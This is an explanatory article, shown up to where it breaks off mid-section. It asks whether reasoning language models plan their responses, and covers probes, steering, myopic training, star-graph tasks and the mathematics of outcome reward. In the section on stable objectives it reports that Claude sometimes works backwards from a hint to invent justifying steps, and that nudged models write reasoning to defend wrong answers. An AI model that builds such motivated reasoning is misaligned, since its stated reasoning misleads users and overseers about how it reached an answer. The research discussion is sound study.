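# Do reasoning models plan their whole response toward a learned objective?

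## What does it mean to say that a model plans its whole response?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a given piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which produce text in small pieces, in order, and cannot delete a piece once it has appeared. Even so, the result often reads as though the model had chosen the ending before it began. For example, a solution may introduce in its second line a quantity that it needs only in its last, or an essay may open with the point it goes on to prove. Researchers disagree about why. Some think that the models work toward an end fixed in advance. Others think that a model which continues sensibly from each point will reach a sensible ending anyway, without anything inside it that deserves to be called a plan. They disagree partly about how the models work and partly because people use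 the word "planning" for several claims that need quite different evidence.

### How a language model writes

The small pieces are tokens, each about a word or part of one. To produce the next token, the model turns each token in the user's prompt and in the text generated so far into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of component in these layers: attention layers, which move information from one token position to another, and MLP layers, which process the information at each position separately. The list of numbers at a given position and layer is called a hidden state, or activation. The model uses the final hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends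 it to the text and repeats the procedure until the model produces a token that marks the end. The response is all the text after the prompt.

In symbols, the probability of a whole text is a product with one factor per token, which *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) sets out as the standard starting point:

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This formula is compatible with foresight, because any probability distribution over texts factorises in this way, including that of a person who composes a whole speech and then dictates it word by word. The formula specifies the order in which the text comes out, but not how the model computes each factor. The architecture also allows foresight. Attention lets later positions read what the layers computed at earlier ones, so a model could in principle make a choice at one point, write several other words, and then use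 that choice.

Training begins with next-token prediction. Developers take existing text and adjust the model so that, given the true preceding tokens, it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually follows. This produces a base model, which simply continues text. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2, an old base model. After the words "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued with an invented sentence about a president who resigned under fire. Further training turns a base model into an assistant that answers. A reasoning model also writes a chain of thought, often a long one, before its final answer. Developers usually instil this by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes complete responses, a program or another model scores each one, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones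 more likely. The reasoning model still generates one token at a time, but it makes many more passes through its layers before it has to answer, and it can read its own earlier working.

### Reading and changing hidden states

A model might hold a plan in its hidden states without writing it out, so researchers train probes, which are small classifiers or regressions that read some property off those states. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), for instance, uses a hidden state from somewhere in a chain of thought to predict each of the next eight tokens, counting a hit when the true token is among the five best guesses. A hit shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the model uses it, or even that the information is about the future. The same study also tried to predict the length of the reasoning from its first hidden states. On a task called Parity, that length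 typically grows in proportion to the length of the question, so a probe can succeed by measuring the question.

Steering tests whether a model uses the information in its hidden states. Researchers change those states while the model is generating, usually by adding or subtracting a vector that represents a concept, and watch how the output changes. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered Austin. When they suppressed the internal representation of Texas and inserted the one for California, it answered Sacramento. The model had used an intermediate step, "Texas", that appears nowhere in the text. However, a large enough change to the hidden states makes the output incoherent. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language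 Models*, used steering to look for plans in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and excluded cases in which the steered output became nonsense.

### The argument from training and the argument from computation

In the May 2026 essay *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, the blogger Boris the Brave argues that models look ahead. Boris accepts "next token prediction" as a fair description of base training but objects to people inferring from it that a model composes at the last minute. Even in base training, a computation at one token feeds into the predictions of all later tokens, so training tends to favour computations that help with many of them. Reinforcement learning goes further because it scores the whole response. By the end of it, Boris writes of the model, "there's no meaningful sense that it's trying to 'predict' any specific token"; the model makes choices that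 lead to good outcomes overall.

The essay compares this to a spy in a foreign city who wants to drive like a local. Local drivers rarely make U-turns or enter dead ends, and the spy can copy that much turn by turn. But local drivers are mostly going somewhere, so to be really convincing the spy needs a destination and a map. The spy still makes the turns one at a time, but they are the least important part of the thinking.

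This establishes that a system which imitates purposeful writing would benefit from having a destination, but not that any given model has one. The essay concedes in a footnote that a non-reasoning model, unlike the spy, cannot pick a distant city at random and drive there. It is also risky to infer a model's internal mechanism from how it was trained. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* defends models against the "mere predictor" label by distinguishing what shaped a system from what happens inside it. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. By the same reasoning, if training on next tokens does not make a model think about next tokens, then reinforcement learning on whole responses does not by itself make it think about whole responses.

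A reader of The Argument objected that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage of training, and that later training only shifts the distribution of their predictions. This correctly describes how models produce output, but it doesn't settle whether they plan, because a model could generate text one token at a time whether it was planning or improvising.

A more serious objection concerns the amount of computation a model does. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that a system which takes constant time to produce each token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". Gemma-2-2B, for example, sends every token through the same 26 layers, whether the next token is a comma or the answer to a hard problem. They give the example of a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem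 in first-order logic follows from a set of axioms. Some of these questions take enormously more work than others, and no procedure is sure to finish on all of them. A model that must reply in one word does the same amount of computation for every question, so it is not working out the proof.

*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) argues that a language model instead does "approximate retrieval", reconstructing a plausible answer from patterns in its training text. The group's evidence came from Blocks World, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 206 of 600 instances. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved 26. Such renaming does not affect conventional planning software.

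Those scores are from 2024, and reasoning models have since done better, within limits. In *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems with added constraints, the performance of a group of reasoning models that included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 fell sharply as the number of constraints increased. But solving a planning problem someone else has set differs from planning one's own response. A model could fail to restack the blocks and still choose a rhyme before writing the line. Blocks World scores measure how good a model's solutions are, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it looked ahead while writing them.

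The point about fixed computation has mathematical support. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves a result about transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Without a chain of thought, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a narrow class called AC⁰, roughly those that suit a shallow, highly parallel circuit. With T steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size T can solve. Kambhampati's group had anticipated this reply and answered that chain of thought changes the original prompt or training. That objection is fair for a chatbot that has to answer in a word, but much weaker for a reasoning model, which normally produces a long chain of thought.

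The objection is still right that a model can work out only so much between one token and the next. If a problem needs a long series of dependent steps, the model cannot carry them all out in its hidden states before it writes the first word, so the result is not available at that point unless the model recalls or guesses it. Holding a topic, a method, a rhyme or a hunch about the answer takes much less computation. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the limit reduces performance. Models trained to feed their own hidden states back in for several steps before committing to a token substantially outperformed ordinary ones on mazes and Sudoku. The objection therefore limits what a plan could contain, but does not show that there are no plans.

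### Four claims in one word

A reasoning model asked how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly might write 360 as 2³ × 3² × 5, add one to each exponent, multiply 4 × 3 × 2, and answer 24. Someone who says the model planned this response could mean any of the following.

**Training scored the whole response.** A checker compared the final number with the correct one and gave the entire text a single score, such as 1 or 0. A reliable account of the developer's procedure is enough to establish this. The scoring may have had little effect on the text. If the model could already do the sum, it might have learned only to put the final number where the checker reads it.

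**Training shaped the response as a whole.** Suppose the model used to begin such questions in two ways, sometimes by trying divisors one at a time and sometimes by factorising. Factorising led to the correct number more often, so training made that opening more common. To test a claim like this, researchers compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning. They check whether the differences run through the whole response or are limited to a few tokens, and whether early steps have changed in ways that help only later. The claim can be true even if the model doesn't look ahead as it writes. The model may factorise because the question is of a familiar type, while its hidden states contain nothing about 24 or the multiplication to come. Its training history then explains the connection between the beginning and the end.

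**The model planned later parts in advance.** This claim is about hidden states during generation. In forward planning, the model represents a later word or answer before writing it, and this representation causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the same representation also affects the words in between, so that they lead up to the target. A latent plan, which the model holds in its hidden states without writing it down, requires both. In the example, the model would represent the number 24 by the first line, perhaps as a guess, and this representation would influence its choice of steps. A probe could provide initial evidence, but confirming the plan would require steering to show that removing the early representation changes both the answer and the steps leading to it.

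**The plan served a stable objective.** Suppose the model did aim at 24 from the start. It might have been aiming for the correct answer, an answer that a checker would accept, or one that would please the user, and on this question all three are 24. A learned objective is whatever a model's choices consistently promote, so no single response can reveal it. Researchers need cases in which these aims would lead to different answers, such as when the user has already said that the answer is 20, and they need to see the same preference across many such cases. A model could plan carefully toward 24 with one user and 20 with the next without having a constant aim. Something close to this does happen. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude, when given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, sometimes works backwards from the hint to find steps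 that would lead to that answer.

Planning can also appear before reinforcement learning. Nainani and colleagues found signs of it in the base version of Gemma-2-2B and concluded that later instruction tuning had refined the behaviour rather than created it.

### Improvising and planning

Coherent text doesn't prove that a model planned it, although most readers infer a plan from it, because a model that improvises could produce the same text. Lindsey and colleagues illustrate this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude 3.5 Haiku followed it with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce that second line by settling on "rabbit" before writing "His", or by choosing plausible words one after another and looking for a word that fits both the sense and the rhyme only when it reaches the final position.

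A model that improvises can still write fairly coherent text, because each word limits what can follow. After "like a starving", few nouns make sense, and even fewer also rhyme. The people who wrote the training text mostly knew how their text would end, and a model that has learned which words tend to come before which endings will reproduce much of their coherence without their foresight. Improvisation can also solve the sum about 360. If each line follows correctly from the one before, the last line will be right whether or not the model represented it earlier.

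Models seem to differ in whether they plan when completing a rhyming couplet. Anthropic's researchers expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to improvise but found that it planned. Gemma-2-2B completed the same couplet with an acceptable rhyme but showed no sign of planning in tests by Nainani and colleagues.

With reasoning models, the finished text is an even poorer guide to whether the model planned ahead. The model can try and abandon several approaches in its chain of thought before giving a final answer that looks purposeful. The chain of thought can also contain an explicit plan. *LexiCon* reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 divided a goal into subgoals in its written output and then planned for each. This written planning doesn't show whether the hidden states held anything further ahead. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam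 and colleagues, 2025) goes further and denies that such text lets readers interpret how the model reached its answer.

To tell the two explanations apart, Nainani and colleagues require an internal feature that points to a word the model has not yet written (the target). When they subtract that feature at an earlier position and let the model continue, the next word must change, at least one word on the way to the target must change, and the target must disappear. If the feature matters only just before the target, they call it improvisation. They also exclude any target that already appears in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it there.

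That last rule bears on an argument in *What's the plan?* (2026). Models nudged toward a wrong answer often write reasoning to justify it, and the paper treats this as a sign of implicit planning because the models must have been considering the answer before they began reasoning. Perhaps they were, but the nudge itself can supply that answer. A target that the model came up with on its own would be better evidence.

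## Why would training make a model look ahead?

Both stages of a reasoning model's training, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, could produce lookahead. In next-token prediction, an early hidden state that helps the model predict much later words lowers the total error, so training tends to strengthen it. In reinforcement learning, an opening that usually leads to a good ending earns better scores. Neither guarantees that the model computes anything about the ending while it writes the opening. On one very simple task, next-token prediction fails to teach the lookahead the task needs.

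### What the chain rule allows

The chain rule of probability, which gives the probability of a text as a product, holds even when the writer began with the ending. Suppose an author writes two-letter texts and always chooses the second letter first. With probability 0.7 the author chooses A and puts B in front of it, making BA. Otherwise the author chooses B and puts A in front, making AB. A program that writes from left to right can produce the same texts with the same probabilities if it writes B first with probability 0.7, and A first otherwise, then adds the remaining letter. As Noci and colleagues note, the left-to-right product is only one possible factorisation of a distribution, and the author in this example uses another, which starts from the ending.

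*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate next-token probabilities from the probabilities of whole texts. The probability of a beginning is the sum of the probabilities of all complete texts that start that way. The probability of a next token is the probability of the beginning with that token added, divided by the probability of the beginning without it. Each distribution over whole texts corresponds to exactly one set of next-token probabilities, and vice versa. Because the sums include every possible ending, a correct next-token probability already depends on what could come later.

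A suitable next-token predictor exists for any kind of text, including text that somebody planned, but this doesn't prove that training will find it. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) calls the existence of such a predictor the most tempting defence of next-token prediction. Critics usually reply that small errors accumulate. A model that gets 1% of tokens wrong has a chance of over 86% of making at least one error in 200 tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan think the more serious question is whether next-token training can fail to produce an accurate predictor in the first place. A model that makes errors while writing may still have learned a good plan, and a program that checks the output and backtracks might recover it.

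### How later words train earlier hidden states

Next-token prediction minimises a loss, a measure of error that adds up over the text:

loss = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Training software computes the gradient of this loss, which gives the direction in which to adjust the model's weights (its internal parameters) to reduce the error. It does this by tracing each token's error back through every computation that contributed to it. For example, the layers at the tenth position in a text produce hidden states that help predict the eleventh token, but attention at later positions can also read some of those states. The error on the fiftieth token therefore depends partly on what the layers computed at the tenth position, so training also adjusts that earlier computation to reduce the later error.

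Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this gradient as a triangular table, with an entry for each position paired with itself and with every later position whose error it can affect. A table for 64 positions has 2,080 entries, and only 64 link a position to its own prediction. Many of the others may be tiny, but together they are how next-token training can favour preparing for later tokens.

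Earlier hidden states contain information useful for predicting later words, and Wu and colleagues distinguish two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will be useful later, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the features that best predict the next token happen to be the ones that later positions also need. For instance, a hidden state that marks the narrator of a story as a doctor helps predict both the next word and words a page later, so including it doesn't make the next prediction worse.

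To separate the two, they trained models "myopically". Later positions could still read earlier hidden states, but the software blocked prediction errors at those positions from adjusting the computations that had produced the states. A myopic model can use breadcrumbs, but training doesn't reward it for pre-caching. They call the difference in loss between the ordinary and myopic models the myopia gap, and it measures how much pre-caching contributes.

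They first built an artificial task on which pre-caching should help. At each position the model receives a random number x and a switch. It should output x when the switch is off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. A small two-layer transformer would struggle to compute ten sines at once. The efficient method is to compute and store each sine when its number arrives, even though the current output doesn't need it, and add up the stored values when the switch comes on.

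The ordinary model learned to do this. With the switch on at 30% of positions, its scaled error was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero. Even with the switch on at 1% of positions, where about nine in ten of the sines are never needed, the ordinary model's error was 0.096 and the myopic model's was 1.10. Probes also found the sine of the current number after the first layer. A linear probe could not have computed that sine from x alone, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear correlation.

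Ordinary language gave a much weaker result. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model had an average loss per token of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, where lower is better. A model with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so myopic training kept about 94% of the benefit of context. The myopic model was slightly ahead at the start of a passage, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but fell behind as the passage went on.

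They also trained a model that took its record of the past from the ordinary model but was trained only to predict the next token. It scored 3.26, so helping later tokens worsened the ordinary model's score by only about 0.02. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in small language models.

In Pythia, a family of open models, the gap widened as model size increased from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This experiment continued training from finished models because its dataset was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. The trend suggests more pre-caching in today's largest models, but those have far more than 2.8 billion parameters, and 64-token passages are too short to show whether a model prepares for a conclusion thousands of tokens away.

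The myopia gap is also an imperfect measure of planning. A stored sine is preparation, but it is an intermediate result, not a target the model is writing toward. Conversely, a real plan could arise as a breadcrumb. If a hidden state represents "rabbit" at the start of a line of verse, it may help the model predict "hunger" and "starving" as well as the rhyme, because the human poets in the training data chose their words to reach their rhymes. Even myopic training would favour such a representation. A small gap therefore shows that the model sacrifices little for later tokens, but the model could still have a latent plan.

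How far ahead a model looks seems to depend a lot on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compares models trained to predict one token with models trained to predict several at once, and measures how much information about later tokens is present before the model produces its next one. This information faded steadily with distance on text from a formal grammar, but stayed comparatively high in both kinds of model on a long path-finding task. So ordinary next-token training can produce hidden states that carry information about much later tokens when the task requires it.

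### A planning task that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a task that requires lookahead, and models trained in the ordinary way do no better than chance on it. The task uses a star-shaped graph, with several arms running outward from a central node. The prompt lists all the connections in random order, then names the centre and the tip of one arm. The model must write out the nodes from the centre to that tip. For example, if two of the arms are 5 → 17 → 42 and 5 → 8 → 63, and the goal is 63, the correct response is 5, 8, 63.

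The only difficult choice is the first step away from the centre. The model can't tell whether 8 or 17 is right without tracing the path back from 63, which is easy because each node has only one connection leading back toward the centre. After the first step, each node has only one connection leading outward, so no choices remain.

The trouble comes from teacher forcing, the usual practice of training a model on the correct preceding tokens rather than its own predictions. When the model learns to predict 63, its input already contains the correct 8, so it can look up the single connection that leads out of 8 and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. The cheat works for every token except the first step, and once the model learns it, predicting the later tokens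 no longer pushes it to learn the backward trace.

The model must then learn that trace from the first step alone. This is hard because the trace is a chain of lookups, and a procedure that gets four out of five right does no better than a random one, so getting close does not reduce the training loss. If each of five lookups could be any of ten operations, there would be 100,000 combinations to search. Under some simplifying assumptions, Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that the search grows exponentially with the length of the path.

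They tested a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a model with a different architecture. All three fitted up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right path about as often as if they had picked an arm at random, or about one time in five on a star with five arms. The models had not learned to choose the right arm. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the models followed that arm to its tip almost every time on most graphs, whether or not it led to the goal.

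Two changes to the training support this diagnosis. When the researchers trained models to give the path in reverse order, performance rose sharply, even for models trained from scratch, because reversing the path removed the hard choice. They also tried "teacherless" training, in which a row of identical dummy tokens replaces the correct answer in the model's input. With no earlier answer tokens to look up, the model has to work from the graph alone. This was too hard to learn on most graphs, but on some of the easier ones the models solved the whole problem, including the first step, and learned the tokens nearest the goal before the others.

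Blondel and colleagues draw a different lesson from these failures. They prove that the teacher-forcing loss reaches its minimum at the correct distribution over whole responses, provided the model is flexible enough to represent any next-token probabilities. On the star with five arms, a model that guesses the first step has an average loss of log 5, about 1.61, at that token, while a model that traces the path has zero loss there. The loss therefore favours lookahead, but the minimum is hard to reach. In support, Blondel and colleagues cite *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024), which they summarise as attributing the failures to spurious correlations that models pick up under weak supervision rather than to a structural limitation.

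The two positions are compatible, since one is about the best possible model and the other is about the model that training finds. The second matters more to whether real models plan. It is less clear how closely the star graphs resemble ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a similar shortcut could affect how models learn to write fiction. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that draws on the backstory, although the author had to devise the backstory first. A model could learn to write plausible resolutions from the preceding text without learning to set them up. They have not tested this, and the star task is an extreme case because all its difficulty lies in one token. Other researchers have found signs of planning in the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that the failure is not universal.

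### Training methods that add lookahead

Several groups have tried to build lookahead into training. In the usual procedure, the model must settle on a single choice at every step and spends the same computation on easy and hard tokens. Noci and colleagues' method is meant to address both limitations by running hidden states forward for several steps before the model commits to a token. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes an earlier approach, in which the model uses possible continuations to choose the next token. These models outperformed larger ordinary transformers on several tasks. According to the paper, however, the benefit on some of these tasks may have come from the extra computation rather than the continuations, so a gain from a lookahead method does not by itself show that the model looked ahead.

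*Looking beyond the next token* describes another weakness of teacher forcing, called exposure bias. During training the model predicts each token from correct preceding tokens, but when writing for a user it predicts from its own, including any mistakes. Reinforcement learning removes this mismatch by training on the model's own responses. In *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) object that the usual version for reasoning models scores each response with only a single number and makes the model's probabilities less reliable. Their alternative compares statistics of the model's generated text with those of real completions. They report that it matched reinforcement learning on accuracy without a reward.

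### One score for a whole response

Most reasoning models nevertheless learn from an outcome reward, a single score for the finished response. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, training tries to raise the average score:

J = Σ p(y | x) × r(x, y)

The sum runs over all possible responses. To increase J, the software needs its gradient, written ∇J. Only the probabilities depend on the model's weights, and the gradient of a probability p equals p times the gradient of log p. This gives

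∇J = Σ p(y | x) × r(x, y) × ∇ log p(y | x)

By the chain rule, log p(y | x) is a sum with one term per token. The gradient is therefore the average, over responses that the model generates, of

r(x, y) × [∇ log p(y₁ | x) + ∇ log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

This is the policy gradient. In practice, the software generates some responses, scores them, and changes the weights to make each token more likely in proportion to its response's score. The same r multiplies every term in the brackets, so a score given after the last token also trains the model's choice of the first token.

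*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) applies this kind of reward to path-finding. The model receives a fixed reward if the finished path is valid and none otherwise. The paper also considers a scheme that penalises each step between unconnected nodes. The outcome reward alone indicates that a path failed, but not where.

Multiplying by the raw score is noisy, so developers normally subtract a baseline. This doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the response it is applied to. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, compares responses to the same prompt with one another. The software generates a group of responses, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

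advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation

Suppose a group of four responses scores 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, including tokens in any mistaken steps of the correct response and any sound steps of the incorrect ones. If all four responses had scored the same, the advantages would all be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

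This crude allocation can still teach a model a sensible opening. Suppose a model writes two tokens, each either A or B, and earns a reward of 1 only for "BA". At first it chooses at random, and a group of four responses contains one each of AA, AB, BA and BB. The two responses that begin with B have advantages of 1.73 and −0.58, which add up to 1.15. The two that begin with A have −0.58 each, or −1.15 together. Training therefore makes B more likely as the first token, even though the reward also depends on the second. After B, A becomes more likely as the second token. After A, both choices receive the same −0.58, so their relative probabilities don't change.

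The more often the model already follows B with A, the more strongly training favours opening with B. The average reward in this example is the probability of opening with B times the probability of following it with A. If the model never wrote A after B, opening with B would never lead to a reward, and training would get no signal about the first token. Outcome reward thus favours openings that the model currently tends to finish successfully. An opening that a better model could turn into an excellent solution gets no credit until this model can sometimes complete it.

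Training can change some tokens more than others even when every token has the same advantage. In the usual way of computing probabilities, the direct push on the score of the chosen token is the advantage times (1 − p), where p is the probability the token already had. With an advantage of 1.73, a token that had probability 0.99 gets a push of about 0.02, and one that had probability 0.30 gets about 1.21. Experiments are needed to show which parts of a response change in practice.

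### The best distribution under a penalty

The policy gradient gives a direction of change but not where the change would end. In a common version of the procedure, mathematicians can answer that exactly. Developers often subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then aims to maximise

average reward − b × KL(p, p_ref)

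KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(p / p_ref) over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The number b sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this quantity is

p*(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / b) / Z(x)

where exp(u) means e to the power u and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute the formula for p* into the quantity that training maximises. The quantity becomes b log Z(x) − b × KL(p, p*). The first term is the same for every model, and the second is largest, at zero, when p equals p*.

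The ideal model multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. In the two-token example, with a reference model that chooses at random and b = 0.5, the factor is exp(1 / 0.5), or about 7.39, for "BA" and 1 for every other response.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Factor | Ideal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.096 |
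| AB | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.096 |
| BA | 0.25 | 1 | 7.39 | 0.711 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0.096 |

Adding the probabilities of the two responses that start with B gives the probability of B as the first token, which is 0.711 + 0.096, or about 0.81, up from 0.50. That B earns no reward by itself, since "BB" scores zero. Given B, the probability of A as the second token is 0.711 / 0.807, or about 0.88. If the first token is A, no response can succeed, so A and B each stay at 0.50 for the second token.

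The same result has a token-by-token form, which uses a quantity called the soft value. For an unfinished response s, the soft value V(s) is

V(s) = b log Σ p_ref(ending | s) × exp(r / b)

The sum runs over all possible endings, and r is the reward of the complete response that each ending produces. V(s) is a kind of average of the rewards still available from s, with extra weight on the higher ones. In the example, the soft value after A is 0 because every ending fails. After B it is about 0.72, which is between 0.5, the average reward for random continuation, and 1, the reward for the best ending. Before the first token, it is about 0.48.

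If the reward comes only at the end, the ideal probability of each token is the reference probability multiplied by exp([V(after the token) − V(before it)] / b). For the opening B, this gives 0.50 × exp((0.72 − 0.48) / 0.5), or about 0.81 as before. So the more a token improves the prospects for the rest of the response, the more the ideal model raises its probability above the reference.

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this relation to argue that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) assigns credit to individual tokens, even though it treats each response as a single choice. DPO trains on pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. In the two-token example, b times the logarithm of the factor by which training raises the token's probability is about 0.24 for the opening B and 0.28 for the A that follows. These add up to 0.52, the final reward of 1 minus the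 starting soft value of 0.48. Nearly half of the total adjustment therefore falls on a token that comes before any reward.

Blondel and colleagues derive the correspondence for the case b = 1. They compare ordinary language models, which assign probabilities one token at a time, with energy-based models, which score whole sequences and then turn the scores into probabilities. The ideal distribution under the penalty is an energy-based model. Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model can represent exactly the same distributions, as long as the ordinary model's token scores include the soft value of what could follow. They conclude that a model that writes one token at a time can look ahead.

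The proof by Blondel and colleagues also shows how hard the token-by-token model's task would be. Computing the soft value by brute force means going through every continuation, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ continuations of just ten tokens. The reverse conversion, from token scores to a score for a given sequence, takes work that grows only in proportion to the sequence's length. They count this imbalance among the limitations of their result, since the network must judge how well a token fits locally and also estimate the value of everything that might follow, while reading only the text so far.

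Some training recipes for reasoning models drop the penalty. As b approaches zero, the ideal distribution concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, so in the example the model would always write "BA". When several responses are equally correct, however, a model that gives the same one every time scores as well under the unpenalised objective as one that varies its solutions. Which of them a model learns to give, and how often, depends on where it started and on the course of its training, which the formula doesn't describe.

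### Habit or computation

The formula describes what an ideal model would write, but not how a network would produce those probabilities. In the two-token example, a program can reproduce the ideal behaviour exactly with three stored numbers: it writes B first with probability 0.81, writes A after B with probability 0.88, and chooses at random after A. The program doesn't represent the coming A when it writes B. Training made B the likely first token because responses that start with B tend to turn out well.

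*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* describes this possibility in a footnote, using psychology's terms "system 2" for slow deliberation and "system 1" for automatic response. It suggests that training a token-by-token model to imitate an energy-based one amounts to "compiling system 2 into system 1". Training compares the endings of many sampled responses, so the finished model no longer has to. In the example about the divisors of 360, starting with the factorisation could be a habit of this sort.

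Habits of this kind fail when a new prompt changes which opening is right. On the star graphs, no first step is good in general, because the node numbers and the goal change every time. To choose the right arm reliably on new graphs, a model would have to compute something about the goal before taking the first step. Success on unfamiliar prompts where early choices depend on distant consequences is therefore better evidence of lookahead than a good opening to a familiar type of question. But a model could also have learned a general rule for recognising promising openings without representing any particular ending, just as a chess player may sense that a position is strong without seeing how the game will finish.

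The mathematical guarantees for real networks are also fairly loose. Blondel and colleagues bound the divergence between the ideal distribution and an approximate model by 2T times the largest error in any token score, where T is the maximum length of a response. For a chain of thought of up to 10,000 tokens, a largest error of 0.001 gives a bound of 20, so the two distributions could differ greatly. They also tested the theory on very small models, with few possible tokens and short texts, so that they could calculate the ideal distribution exactly, and training did approach the predicted minimum. Long chains of thought over a full vocabulary are much harder, and the star graphs show that training can stall well short of the minimum even on short answers.

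It isn't clear that outcome reward would help a model that had stalled in this way. On a star with four arms, a model that guesses will succeed about once in four attempts, so a typical group of four would score 1, 0, 0, 0. The reward would reinforce the correct first step on that graph. But teacher forcing had already supplied the correct first step for every training graph, and the models still didn't learn to trace the path backward.

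Reinforcement learning, unlike ordinary training on the bare answers, lets the model write other tokens before it answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that finding the first step takes an implicit chain of thought, the reversed path, which their training data never provides in advance. A reasoning model could write the path backward from the goal in its chain of thought and then copy it out in the right order. If it did this even occasionally, those responses would succeed more often than guesses, and the policy gradient would make them more common. An outcome reward checks only the final answer, so it gives such a response the same score as one in which the model traced the path in its hidden states before writing anything. It therefore encourages the model to get the first step right, but not particularly to do so with a latent plan.

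## How much of a response can be read from the model before it is written?

Before a model writes its first token, its hidden states contain a good deal of information about the response. Probes can predict roughly how long the response will be, which animal will appear in a story and, on easy questions, which answer the model is likely to give. When an answer takes many steps to work out, probes can predict it only once the model has almost finished. It is unclear whether the early information amounts to a plan, since a probe may pick up a property of the prompt or something the model never uses.

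### The next few words

In *Future Lens*, an early study that looked only a few tokens ahead, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked how much of the coming text a single hidden state contains. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" must contain "New", because the model is about to write it. They wanted to know whether it also contains "York" and "City".

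Their simplest method was to train a linear probe for each later token. A more successful one was to copy the hidden state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and see whether the model produced the original continuation. This worked best when they replaced the unrelated prompt's words with ten vectors trained to draw out information about later tokens. This version recovered later tokens more than 48% of the time when the hidden state came from layers near the middle of the network. A bigram model, which guesses each token from the one before it, got the token after next right 20.1% of the time.

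The test favoured predictable text, though. Pal and colleagues kept only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. In the copying experiments, the model also received the words in between, so its input already included "New" when it predicted "York". When GPT-J's confidence in the next token was above 90%, the method recovered the following token 95% of the time, but when confidence was below 30%, it did so only 26% of the time. If a hidden state contains "York" once the model is confident of "New", that may reflect little more than how often the two words occur together.

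### Properties of the whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied probes to whole responses in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. One of their experiments was on stories.

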